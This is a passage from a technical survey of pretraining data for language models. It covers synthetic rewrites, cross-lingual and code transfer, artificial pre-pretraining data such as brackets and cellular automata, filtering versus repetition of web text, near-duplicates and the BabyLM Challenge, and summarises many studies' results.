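Keeping the real text along with every generated corpus limits how much error builds up, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each model has to learn just one number, such as average sentence length, and estimating it from one corpus gives an error with a variance of 1. If each generated corpus replaces the last, every round adds another 1, and the variance reaches 10 after ten rounds. If the developer keeps all the text, the tenth corpus is only a tenth of the total, so its error counts for a tenth as much and adds 1/100 to the variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … reaches 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds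 1.65.

Other researchers have argued that a single round is enough to do damage. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment on a 124-million-parameter model in which making just 1% of the training text synthetic was harmful. They tested this more widely by training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Rewritten web pages did not cause this damage. Textbook chapters did worse. A model wrote these from a few keywords, so it had to supply the facts itself instead of taking them from an existing page. Training on them alone gave a much higher loss than training on web text, and a mixture with one-third textbooks only overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens.

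### How much of the mixture should be rewritten?

Training only on rewrites was no better than training only on web text in Kang's experiments. A mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text was much better than either, and with large amounts of training it reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster. But the web text was unfiltered and the loss was measured mostly on tidier sources, so some of the speed-up probably comes from cleaning up bad pages, which careful filtering might also achieve. The speed-up also isn't a data efficiency multiplier, because these models never ran out of fresh text.

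In a finer search, the best share of Wikipedia-style rewrites was consistently around 30%, which usually beat the 50% that Maini and colleagues used. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% to 30% as the models and corpora grew. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs.

When the original text is scarce, the best share can be much higher:

| Experiment | Original text | Share of generated text |
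|---|---|---|
| Kang, Wikipedia-style rewrites | Fresh throughout | About 30% |
| Yang, larger experiment | 50 billion tokens, 17.5 epochs | 12.5% |
| Yang, smaller experiment | 10 billion tokens, 12.5 epochs | 37.5% |
| Kim, 32 shuffled rewrites | 200 million tokens, 16 epochs | 75% |
| Kim, 32-part megadocs | 200 million tokens, 32 epochs | 90% |

For Kim and colleagues, the share includes the copies of the originals in the second stream. Each rewritten page in Kang's experiments replaced a page the model had never read, whereas in Kim's it replaced yet another reading of the same page, which was worth much less than a new page. Yang's shares are lower even though the originals were repeated many times, perhaps because the generator was weaker and the experiment didn't reuse generated documents.

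Even when 75% or 90% of the mixture was generated text, the originals still mattered. In a test with two stitched rewrites per page, leaving out the separate stream of originals raised the loss from 3.456 to 3.521 and removed about 70% of the gain. But the real text in the mixture doesn't have to be the text that was rewritten. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) treats the two as separate choices, so a developer could rewrite poor pages and mix the results with good ones.

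## What can other languages, domains and artificial data supply?

Pretraining is the most successful example of transfer learning, because it lets a model learn later tasks from small datasets. Developers have no larger body of text to prepare a model for pretraining itself, but they can try other sources. Training on English might help a model learn a language that has less text, and training on code might help it learn prose. Developers can also generate unlimited artificial sequences that follow strict rules.

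### How much data does transfer save?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much Python code a model can do without if it has first learned from ordinary text. They trained some transformers only on Python and others on text and then Python. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. This amount, the data saved, followed the formula

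D_T = k·D^α·N^β

D is the amount of Python available, in characters, and N is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. For transfer from text to Python, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. With 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the calculation is:

1. 300,000^0.18 is about 9.7.
2. 40,000,000^0.38 is about 770.
3. The data saved is 19,000 × 9.7 × 770, or about 142 million characters.

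That is about 475 times the amount of Python the developer has. Hernandez and colleagues read a figure of about 1,000 off their graph for the same case, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two.

With 3 million characters of Python, the formula gives a saving of 215 million characters, which is only 72 times what the developer has. If α were zero, pretraining on text would save a fixed amount of Python however much the developer had, and its value of 0.18 isn't far from zero. Text can prepare a model only for what text and code have in common, such as the English words in comments and variable names, so the model has to learn the rest from Python. Adding other programming languages to the pretraining text brings it closer to Python, and with the constants for that mixture, the saving in the first example is nearly four times as large.

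Pretraining can do harm when there is enough Python to train on. Models with 1 million parameters did better from scratch when trained on more than 100 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and suggest that the pretrained parameters may be a bad starting point from which a small model can't recover. They didn't test whether better tuning would fix it. They also didn't tune the models trained from scratch for small datasets, so some of the 475-fold saving may come from a weak baseline.

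*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes a different law, which includes a limit on what more pretraining can do:

L = (A/p^α + G)/f^β + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of data from the target domain, and the exponents have their own values. As p grows, A/p^α shrinks toward zero but the transfer gap G remains. Once that term is negligible, only more target data can lower the loss.

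### An uneven shortage

Transfer saves the most data when the source is huge and the target is small, as with English and most other languages. Even Chinese, with over a billion speakers, is short of web text. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites figures from the internet tracker W3Techs that put Chinese at 1.3% of web content, compared with 5% for Japanese and nearly half for English. Much Chinese writing is on closed platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share data with outside developers. Publishers are also adding bans on AI training. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028, but it lists areas such as manufacturing, energy and healthcare, which suggests specialised data more than general prose.

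If Chinese made up 1.3% of the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, there would be about 4 trillion Chinese tokens, roughly a quarter the size of DeepSeek-V3's training corpus. The estimate is crude because a language's share of web content may differ from its share of usable text. Chinese developers can also train on English, so they need to know how much this helps a model write Chinese.

### Which languages help each other?

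In *ATLAS*, the largest study of this kind, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) report 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure transfer into French, for example, they record the French loss of a model trained on 42 billion tokens of French alone. They then train a second model on equal parts French and another language. If it needs 84 billion tokens in total to reach the same loss, it has used as much French as the first model, and the transfer score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, half of them French, the score is 0.5. They measure 80 language pairs directly with 2-billion-parameter models and estimate the rest of a table of 1,444 pairs from other training results.

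English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, followed by French (16) and Spanish (13). Closely related languages helped each other, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian. A shared writing system mattered more than a shared language family. But the average score was negative even for pairs with the same script (−0.23, compared with −0.39 for different scripts), so two languages picked at random usually interfere with each other. Outside closely related pairs, the help often went in only one direction.

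Interference arises partly because a model of fixed size has to represent both languages. Longpre and colleagues extended the Chinchilla law to K languages:

L = E + A·K^0.11/N^α + B·K^(−0.04)/D^β

D is the amount of text in each language. If a developer quadruples the number of languages without changing N or D, the loss from limited model size rises by 16% and the loss from limited text falls by 5%. Small models therefore tend to get worse when languages are added, while a large model with little text in each language can improve.

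A developer who quadruples the number of languages needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total to keep the loss on each language the same. Each language then needs 32% less text than before, equivalent to a data efficiency multiplier of about 1.5. The scaling law doesn't account for repetition, so it doesn't show whether this saving holds for a language whose text the model has already read many times.

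Longpre and colleagues also continued training a multilingual model on just one language. With 2 billion parameters, it did better than a model trained from scratch until between 144 billion and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. After that, the model trained from scratch did better, much as with Python.

### Does English help with Chinese?

Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) ran the most direct test for Chinese in *Alignment without Transfer*. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on German, French, Arabic or Chinese, with or without an equal amount of English. After 11 billion tokens of the target language, the added English had improved the models' French, made little difference to their German and made their Arabic and Chinese slightly worse. On average, it raised the loss by about half a per cent.

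Tokenisers built for 20, five or two languages gave almost the same results as the one built for 419, even though sharing 64,000 vocabulary entries among 419 languages leaves few for Arabic or Chinese and breaks their text into small pieces. The fairer tokenisers made the models represent equivalent sentences more similarly in their early layers, but this didn't lower the loss.

So English is a poor substitute for Chinese text in a model of this size. English text may be less harmful in a larger model, which has more room for both languages. A model might also learn a fact from an English page and use it to answer a question in Chinese, a benefit that validation loss can miss. Von Rad and colleagues looked for such sharing by disabling the 100 units most responsible for a fact in one language and checking how much this damaged the answer in the other. They found that models with fairer tokenisers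 shared more of these units between languages.

### Can code prepare a model for prose?

Programs are strictly nested and often refer back to names defined much earlier, so training on them might teach a model skills it also needs for prose. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, cite earlier work in which code improved reasoning outside programming. They trained models of roughly 180 to 560 million parameters on code for the first 1% or 5% of a fixed compute budget and on web text for the rest. These models had no lower loss on web text than models trained only on web text.

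At the smallest budget, starting with 1% code raised the average score on 22 benchmarks from 0.088 to 0.104. But starting with a different collection of web text raised it to 0.106, so the gain can't be credited to code. Mixing 5% code into every batch helped the models retain their skill at code but didn't significantly improve their performance on prose. The models were small, and larger ones might reason well enough to benefit. However, most developers already train on code, so it isn't an unused source of data.

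### Training on brackets before text

Artificial data has no such limit. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) first trained models on artificial languages with a single structural rule, then on limited amounts of English, Japanese or Basque. Researchers now call this first stage pre-pretraining.

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) compared several such languages. The best consisted of brackets that must all close but may cross, as in `([{])}`. To predict the next symbol, the model has to keep track of which brackets are still open, however far back they are. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 30 million tokens of brackets and then on web text needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to match the final loss of a baseline trained on 1.63 billion tokens of web text alone. It used 33% fewer tokens, and each bracket token replaced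 about 17 tokens of text.

Training on random strings or too many brackets made the smaller models worse. Sequences that imitated how often short runs of brackets occur, but ignored the rule, helped less than real bracket sequences. After the models were trained on text, the attention heads (parts of the model that look up earlier tokens) most important for brackets were also more useful for text than randomly chosen heads.

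The 33% saving came from one run. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the experiment in six European languages, with three random seeds for each setting. For the smallest models, they tried 48 combinations of natural language, tokeniser and bracket language. Brackets helped in all three runs for 20 combinations and hurt in all three for 6, while the result for the other 22 depended on the seed. English did best, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations, so the earlier success in English may not carry over to the languages with the least data.

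### Lists and cellular automata

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on simple list operations, such as sorting or removing duplicates. After 2.1 million tokens of these exercises, a model reached the same loss on web text with 55% of the usual 655 million tokens. The figures were 67% for code and 86% for mathematics. Larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, also improved.

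Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, generated more varied data as follows:

1. Fill a grid of 12 × 12 cells with random digits.
2. Create a small neural network with random weights, which sets each cell's next digit from the cell and its eight neighbours.
3. Apply the network repeatedly to get a series of grids, and discard the series if it is too repetitive.
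4. Turn each block of 2 × 2 cells into a token and train the language model to predict the tokens in order.

Every sequence follows a different rule, so the model can't memorise the rules and has to infer each one from the earlier grids. A 3-billion-parameter model trained first on 164 million tokens of these sequences and then on 98 billion tokens of educational web text had about 6% lower perplexity than one trained only on the text. It also learned 1.6 times as fast.

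*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026), the largest test, again used crossing brackets. A 3-billion-parameter model trained first on about a billion tokens of brackets averaged 62.3 on ten benchmarks after 63 billion tokens of ordinary data. The baseline averaged 62.0 after 84 billion, so the model trained on brackets needed at least 21 billion fewer tokens of ordinary data to match it. With 7 billion parameters, the average gain was only 0.6 points, about half that of the smaller model.

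| Artificial data | Amount | Largest test | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets, 2025 | 30 million tokens | 1 billion parameters, 1.6 billion tokens | 33% |
| List operations | 2 to 10 million tokens | 1.3 billion parameters, 10.5 billion tokens | 14 to 45%, in smaller models |
| Cellular automata | 164 million tokens | 3 billion parameters, 98 billion tokens | up to 38% |
| Crossing brackets, 2026 | about 1 billion tokens | 7 billion parameters, 75.5 billion tokens | 25%, at 3 billion parameters |

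The last saving is based on benchmark scores and the others on loss. The choice of exercise also matters a lot. The exercise of removing duplicates was among the best that Jiang and colleagues tested, but it lowered the average score by 7.2 points when Yamaguchi and colleagues tried it, possibly because they used about 500 times as much of it.

### Do the savings survive a better baseline?

Stern and colleagues reproduced one of the cellular automata experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and got a similar gain, 5.4% lower perplexity. They then initialized the token embeddings with smaller random numbers. This change alone improved the baseline by 9.0%, and after it the automata data no longer helped.

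Lee and colleagues tested whether the automata merely provide better starting values by comparing their method with initial weights designed to imitate simple statistics of trained ones. The automata did better. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which preserved their sizes but destroyed their arrangement, and performance on the test exercises collapsed. So artificial data does leave useful structure in the weights. But neither team tested the change that Stern and colleagues made, and a well-initialised model may learn the same structure from text quickly enough that artificial data adds little.

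Stern and colleagues also tested whether artificial data is a good use of compute when text is scarce. With 100 million unique tokens and a fixed budget of 10^18 operations, using any of the budget for brackets, automata or a third artificial language gave a higher loss than using all of it for text. With an 881-million-parameter model and 50 billion tokens, brackets and automata again gave no improvement.

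The first of these tests is less severe than it sounds, because the best models had 561 to 708 million parameters, and by the 6ND rule the compute budget allowed them only two to three epochs. At that point, repeated text is still almost as good as fresh text. A separate experiment added artificial data to the usual training on text. This lowered the loss with 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, even with good initial values, but the advantage had disappeared by 1 billion tokens. None of these experiments tested whether artificial data helps once further epochs have stopped helping and weight decay is well tuned, which is what a developer with spare compute would want to know.

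### What can transfer carry?

Artificial data seems to teach models mainly to find and reuse earlier parts of a passage. Jiang and colleagues found that tiny models trained on brackets first could retrieve an item from a list with 98% accuracy, up from about 10%. Hu and colleagues reported that brackets also improve grammar, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent gain on the same test of grammatical sentences. The models in Yamaguchi's study did improve at recalling a list of nouns from earlier in a text, and the benchmarks that improved most reliably also depended on the preceding passage.

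It is less clear where the model stores this skill. For web text, Lee and colleagues found that the benefit came from the attention layers, and that keeping the feed-forward layers from the automata stage hurt performance. With list exercises, Jiang and colleagues found instead that keeping only the feed-forward layers worked best. Stern and colleagues found that models quickly lost their ability to predict brackets and automata once training on text began. That doesn't prove they lost the general skill too, since a model could forget the symbols and still be good at looking back.

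Text in another language, however, can supply facts if someone has written them down in that language, while artificial data such as brackets and automata contain none. Suppose only a Chinese local newspaper names the founder of a certain teahouse. From artificial data, a model can learn to look for the name earlier in the passage, and from other text it can learn that a personal name should come next. If the passage doesn't give the name and a thousand names are equally plausible, the model will give the right one a probability of 0.1%, a loss of 6.9 nats. It can do better only if it is trained on text that identifies the founder.

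## Is it better to repeat good text or add weaker text?

Developers discard most of the web before pretraining. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes one open corpus, DCLM-Baseline, that keeps about 3.8 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A training run of 15 trillion tokens would go through the filtered corpus about four times. A looser set of rules, RefinedWeb, keeps about 13% of the pool, or some 31 trillion tokens including duplicates. With that corpus, the same run would not need a second pass, but it would include more bad pages.

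### The best filter depends on compute

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show clearly that the choice between repeating good data and adding weaker data depends on the computing budget. It used CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A popular filter keeps the 10% of pairs whose captions fit best. When the models processed 128 million pairs in total, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million, the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, models trained on the filtered data had processed each pair more than 30 times, compared with three or four times for models trained on the whole pool.

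Their scaling law assumes that an example loses value exponentially with repetition:

b_k = b·(1/2)^(k/τ)

Here b is the value of an example the first time the model trains on it, k is the number of times the model has already seen it, and τ is the number of repeats that halves its value. Suppose good text is worth three times as much as weak text at first, and τ is 4. After about six repeats, another pass through the good text is worth less than fresh weak text. A developer with a small budget never repeats the good text that many times, so it should filter strictly.

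The figure of 30 repeats may not apply to language models, because CLIP models learn by comparing pairs with one another, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on text in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. DCLM-Baseline contains roughly the best tenth of RefinedWeb, as scored by a quality classifier. Ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline beat one epoch of RefinedWeb, provided that weight decay was higher than usual. The table gives scores on 22 tasks for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline in total.

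| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Doubling weight decay recovered more than half of the performance lost by training for ten epochs. This is one of the largest tests of regularisation on repeated text so far, and its result is consistent with the much smaller experiments of Kim and colleagues.

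Strict filtering also gave better results in German, which has far less text than English. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, trained 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, including repeats. Training on a strictly filtered corpus of 28 billion tokens, repeated 3.6 times, gave an average benchmark score of 39.2%, compared with 34.4% for 100 billion randomly chosen tokens. But another filtered corpus, repeated 4.8 times, gave only 33.1%, so repetition is worthwhile only if the filter picks out better text.

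### Training on everything

In these language experiments, the model went through the weaker text only once, but a developer with more compute could repeat that text too. Mohri and colleagues therefore drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. They compared the best results they could get from each corpus, tuning the number of training steps and the weight decay for every model.

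For a model with 15 million parameters, most of the filters helped however long it trained. For models with 330 million or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions. The loss was measured on cleaner text, including educational web pages, so the bad pages had helped the models predict good ones. This is surprising, since only 28% of the sample passed the filter for English.

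Mohri and colleagues then added web pages whose words they had shuffled into random order. These pages made small models worse but eventually improved a 330-million-parameter model, even when there was twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text. A model can still learn from shuffled pages that "France" and "Paris" tend to occur together. A large model apparently has enough capacity to learn the peculiarities of bad pages without making worse predictions on good ones. False statements in otherwise normal prose should be more harmful, because the model can't tell them apart from true ones. But in a small check of pages related to exam questions, those supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

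The larger the pool of text, the more epochs unfiltered text needs to overtake filtered text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after one epoch with a pool of 670 million tokens, three epochs with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for all 240 trillion tokens the crossover would come at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run. That figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates to a pool 24,000 times larger than any they tested, but it gives no reason to stop filtering at present compute budgets.

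### Repeating the best text most often

A developer doesn't have to choose a single cutoff. The best pages can appear ten times, decent ones twice and poor ones not at all. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, developed a scaling law for such mixtures. They sort documents into groups by quality and calculate how much information the model gains from all of them:

info = Σ f·M·log(K)·(1 − e^(−λR/log(K)))

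For each group, M is the number of unique tokens used, R is the average number of repeats and f is the information per token. K is the total number of training tokens. In the fit, each group has about 40% as much information per token as the group above it. The constant λ rises with model size, so larger models exhaust a document's information in fewer repeats.

They used the law to find the best mixture from a source of 500 billion tokens. Their results can be converted into the number of times each group should appear:

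| Parameters | Training tokens | Best 5% | Next 15% | Next 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 9.1 | 0.9 | almost none |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 19.8 | 6.6 | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 6.6 | 1.8 | almost none |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 15.8 | 5.2 | 2.1 |

Longer training and larger models both favour more variety, as in the experiments of Goyal and colleagues. The law was fitted to 27 training runs of models with at most 1.2 billion parameters, and it predicted results for models of up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%. But its "loss" is calculated from five benchmarks, mostly exam and trivia questions, so the mixtures may suit those benchmarks better than general text. Information also never decreases as R grows, so the law can't represent overfitting, which is a reason to be particularly cautious about the recommendations of 16 or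 20 repeats.

The Allen Institute for AI disclosed that it repeated better web pages more often when training Olmo 3, an open model from 2025.

### Repeating one source in a mixture

The same problem arises when one valuable source, such as medical papers, is scarce and general web text is plentiful. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studied it in over 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. For example, if German makes up 5% of a 10-billion-token run and only 50 million unique German tokens are available, the model trains on each of them ten times.

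The best number of repeats for predicting German reached 15 to 20. Sedova and colleagues contrast this with the four-epoch rule for a whole corpus, and explain it by the steady supply of fresh English, which discourages the model from memorising the German. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the two figures measure different things. Four epochs is roughly where repeated text stops being nearly as good as fresh text, whereas 15 to 20 is where further repeats stop helping at all. A whole corpus can also often be repeated more than four times before further repeats stop helping.

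They also tested quality filters. Training on the best 5% of documents gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion tokens, after which the best 10% did better. At 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the best 10% and 2.80 with the best 1%, which was repeated far more often.

Two other studies seem to disagree about whether a larger model needs more repeats or fewer: *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) and *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026).

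| | Li and colleagues | Wang and Kanamori |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens in the scarce source | Grows with the model | 100 million |
| Total training tokens | Over 100 per parameter | 125 million per repeat |
| Effect of a larger model | Slightly more repeats | Fewer repeats |
| Best number for Wikipedia text | 3 to 4 | 48, 32 and 24 at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters |

The two studies differ mainly in how much fresh text accompanied the repeats. Wang and Kanamori's 520-million-parameter model, trained with eight repeats, received only 0.4 fresh tokens per parameter, while Li and colleagues' models, trained with five repeats, received at least 50. When Li and colleagues kept the total amount of training text fixed, the best number of repeats fell as models grew, as Wang and Kanamori also found. Sedova and colleagues' results fit both studies, since the best number rose with the amount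 of training and fell with model size. If training and model size grow together, the two effects partly cancel.

The designs also explain why the numbers for Wikipedia differ so much. In Wang and Kanamori's design, each extra repeat lengthens training, which a small and undertrained model needs anyway, whereas Li and colleagues fix total training, so each extra repeat replaces fresh web text. Neither figure carries over to a different kind of run. Wang and Kanamori found that using an 80-million-parameter model's best number of repeats for a 520-million-parameter model raised the loss by 0.85 on medical papers and by 2.49 on court decisions.

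The best number of repeats also depends on the kind of text, so the four-epoch rule is an average. Li and colleagues found that five or six repeats worked best for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. Text that the model predicted more accurately could be repeated more times, probably because it contained less random detail to memorise. When they replaced fresh text with repeats, four passes through the mathematics were nearly as good as fresh mathematics, but repeated Wikipedia text was clearly worse than fresh text after two passes.

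Small trial runs can easily mislead a developer about how much scarce text to include. Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of mathematics and plans a full run of 1 trillion tokens, 5% of them mathematics. The full run goes through the mathematics five times, but a trial of 10 billion tokens uses only 500 million tokens of it and repeats none. The trial will therefore make a high share of mathematics look too good. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, found that repeating the text as many times in the trial as in the full run fixes the problem. In this example, the trial would draw its mathematics from only 100 million unique tokens.

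### When a small part is repeated too often

Repeating a small part of a corpus can harm a model more than the size of that part suggests. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained every model on 100 billion tokens and varied the share that was repeated. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% were repeats of a much smaller sample from the same corpus. When that sample was 0.1% of the total, repeated 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model performed about as badly as a model half its size or less trained without repetition.

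Repetition did the most damage when the model could only just memorise the repeated sample, which may have used up much of its capacity. Repeating a larger sample fewer times, or a smaller one many more times, did less damage. A tiny sample takes little capacity to memorise, and a large one is too big to memorise fully.

The models also became worse at copying. Hernandez and colleagues tested this with a paragraph from *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times, which a good model should find easy to predict after the first copy. When only 3% of training tokens were repeated, some models did as badly on this test as a normal model a third of their size, although their loss on ordinary text was no worse than that of a normal model 15% smaller. The attention heads that look for earlier occurrences of a token were also weaker, so memorising the repeated data seems to have displaced a general skill.

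In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the amount of training text matched to model size, and measured the damage as wasted compute. Again, 10% of the tokens were repeats. In the worst case, a 344-million-parameter model was only as good as one trained on unique text with 67% of the compute. If the repeated tokens had been useless, they would have wasted about 10% of the compute, so most of the damage came from what the model learned from them.

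The waste grew from 19% at 34 million parameters to 33% at 344 million, while the most harmful number of repeats fell from about 1,400 to 155. The fitted curve predicts that about eight repeats would be most harmful for a 7-billion-parameter model, which is within the range that developers might choose deliberately. But that model is 20 times larger than any in the study, and for large enough models the curve predicts less than one repeat, which is impossible.

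The repeated sample in these experiments was no better than the rest of the text, so the results don't show that repeating a good source is a mistake. Li and colleagues found that repeating mathematical text up to four times, with its share of training held constant, barely affected the loss on news and scientific papers. Repetition is riskiest when a small source is repeated dozens or hundreds of times, including boilerplate that a developer has failed to remove.

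### Duplicates in meaning

Removing exact copies may not be enough for a capable model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly two documents would change a model's parameters. The changes from an English page and its Chinese translation had little in common for weak models but were more similar for stronger ones, so the translation added less that was new.

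They summarise this with a formula for the effective number of documents:

n_eff = n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

If n documents are drawn from K possible meanings, the effective number of documents depends on ρ, the similarity between the changes that two documents with the same meaning cause in the model. When n and K are both one million, the effective number is about 910,000 if ρ is 0.1 and 530,000 if ρ is 0.9. A model that understands the text better has a higher ρ, so the same corpus gives it fewer effective documents.

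Large corpora also contain more near-duplicates than small samples suggest. Among 192 million educational web pages, the similarity between each page and its nearest neighbour rose faster than expected once the sample exceeded about 10 million pages. In a corpus of rewritten web pages, the same happened at about a tenth of that size. If the theory is right, rewriting could help the largest models less than it has helped small ones. However, Kazdan and colleagues tested the effect on training only in models of up to 344 million parameters and only with exact repeats, which are probably more harmful than translations or paraphrases.

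Duplicates can also be a useful sign of quality, because people copy good pages. Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline. When they kept one copy of each document that appeared at least seven times, they discarded over 96% of documents, but the model scored 45.8, compared with 44.4 for a random selection. When they removed all duplicates before selecting at random, the score fell to 41.7, since rare and common pages then had the same chance of being chosen. Leaving whole groups of duplicates in the training text was much worse, at 34.1.

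### Can pruning beat the power law?

Data pruning ranks individual examples and keeps only the most useful. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher and colleagues argued that with a good enough ranking, error could fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, instead of following a power law. In image classification, they found that error fell faster than a power law.

A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose we want to find a liquid's freezing point from 1,000 random temperatures, each labelled "frozen" or "liquid". These readings locate it to within about a thousandth of the range. Only the readings near the freezing point matter, and about ten well-chosen ones, each halving the remaining range, would locate it equally well. The error falls exponentially with the number of readings kept, but slowly with the number collected, because no selection can be more precise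 than the full set. Pruning therefore saves computation, but it doesn't help a developer who has run out of text, because it requires a larger pool to select from.

Ranking is also harder for web text. Sorscher and colleagues recommended keeping difficult examples when data is plentiful, but a page of serial numbers is difficult to predict and a model learns almost nothing from it. Fang and colleagues ranked documents by a combination of classifier score and number of duplicates. Keeping the best 138 billion of 3.8 trillion tokens raised the benchmark score from 44.4 to 46.1. This is a useful gain, but it isn't evidence of a new scaling law because they tried only one corpus size. When they had 280 billion tokens to choose from, the best method included several copies of the highest-ranked documents. The *InfoLaw* results, which cover many mixtures of quality, still follow a power law, in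 which doubling the information lowers the loss by only 3%.

### How much has better data contributed?

Better selection has nevertheless saved a lot of compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs and corpora from each year between 2019 and 2025. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from pages linked on Reddit to large, carefully filtered collections of web text. At 10^19 operations, they credit better data with a 12.0-fold saving in compute and better models with 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so a newer corpus helped both old and new designs.

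This saves compute, not unique tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations are enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, so even the 2019 corpus, with about 9 billion tokens, would be large enough. A filter can do very well in such a test even if it discards 99% of the web's text. The result therefore can't be compared with the data efficiency multipliers of Kim and colleagues.

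Patel and Han scored the models on ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss isn't comparable when the training corpora differ. Some recent filters use a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model's performance, which may give those filters an advantage on tests of this kind. The training budget was also about 50 million times smaller than that of the largest known training run. Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less for larger models, which have the capacity for weaker text, and they think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible.

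## How much can be learned from a child's share of words?

Children become fluent after hearing fewer than 100 million words, while Llama 3.1 trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest mainly for academic researchers, tests how much a language model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' account of the first round in 2023, uses an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. The organisers rounded this up to 100 million to set the word limit for the main track, called Strict. A second track, Strict-Small, allows 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years.

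More than half of the organisers' 2023 corpus was speech, much of it film subtitles. Only 5% was speech addressed to children, because researchers have transcribed fewer than 10 million words of it.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. GLUE measures understanding, for example whether one sentence follows from another, after the model has trained on labelled examples of each task. Later rounds added tests of how closely models match human behaviour. One measures whether the words a model gives low probability are also those people read slowly, and another measures whether it learns words in the same order as children.

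In 2023 and 2024, participants could train for as many epochs as they liked. Since 2025, a model may process at most 1 billion words in Strict and 100 million in Strict-Small, which is ten epochs of a full-sized corpus. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for the cap in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, which sets out the 2026 rules. Children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times, and in 2024 the entries that used more compute did better, which favoured well-funded groups. The earlier rules are closer to the situation of a developer who has plenty of compute but no more text.

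### Grammar from 100 million words

The 2023 winner in both tracks was ELC-BERT, by Charpentier and Samuel. It learns to restore masked words from the context on both sides, and each of its layers receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. The organisers compared it with Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta:

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
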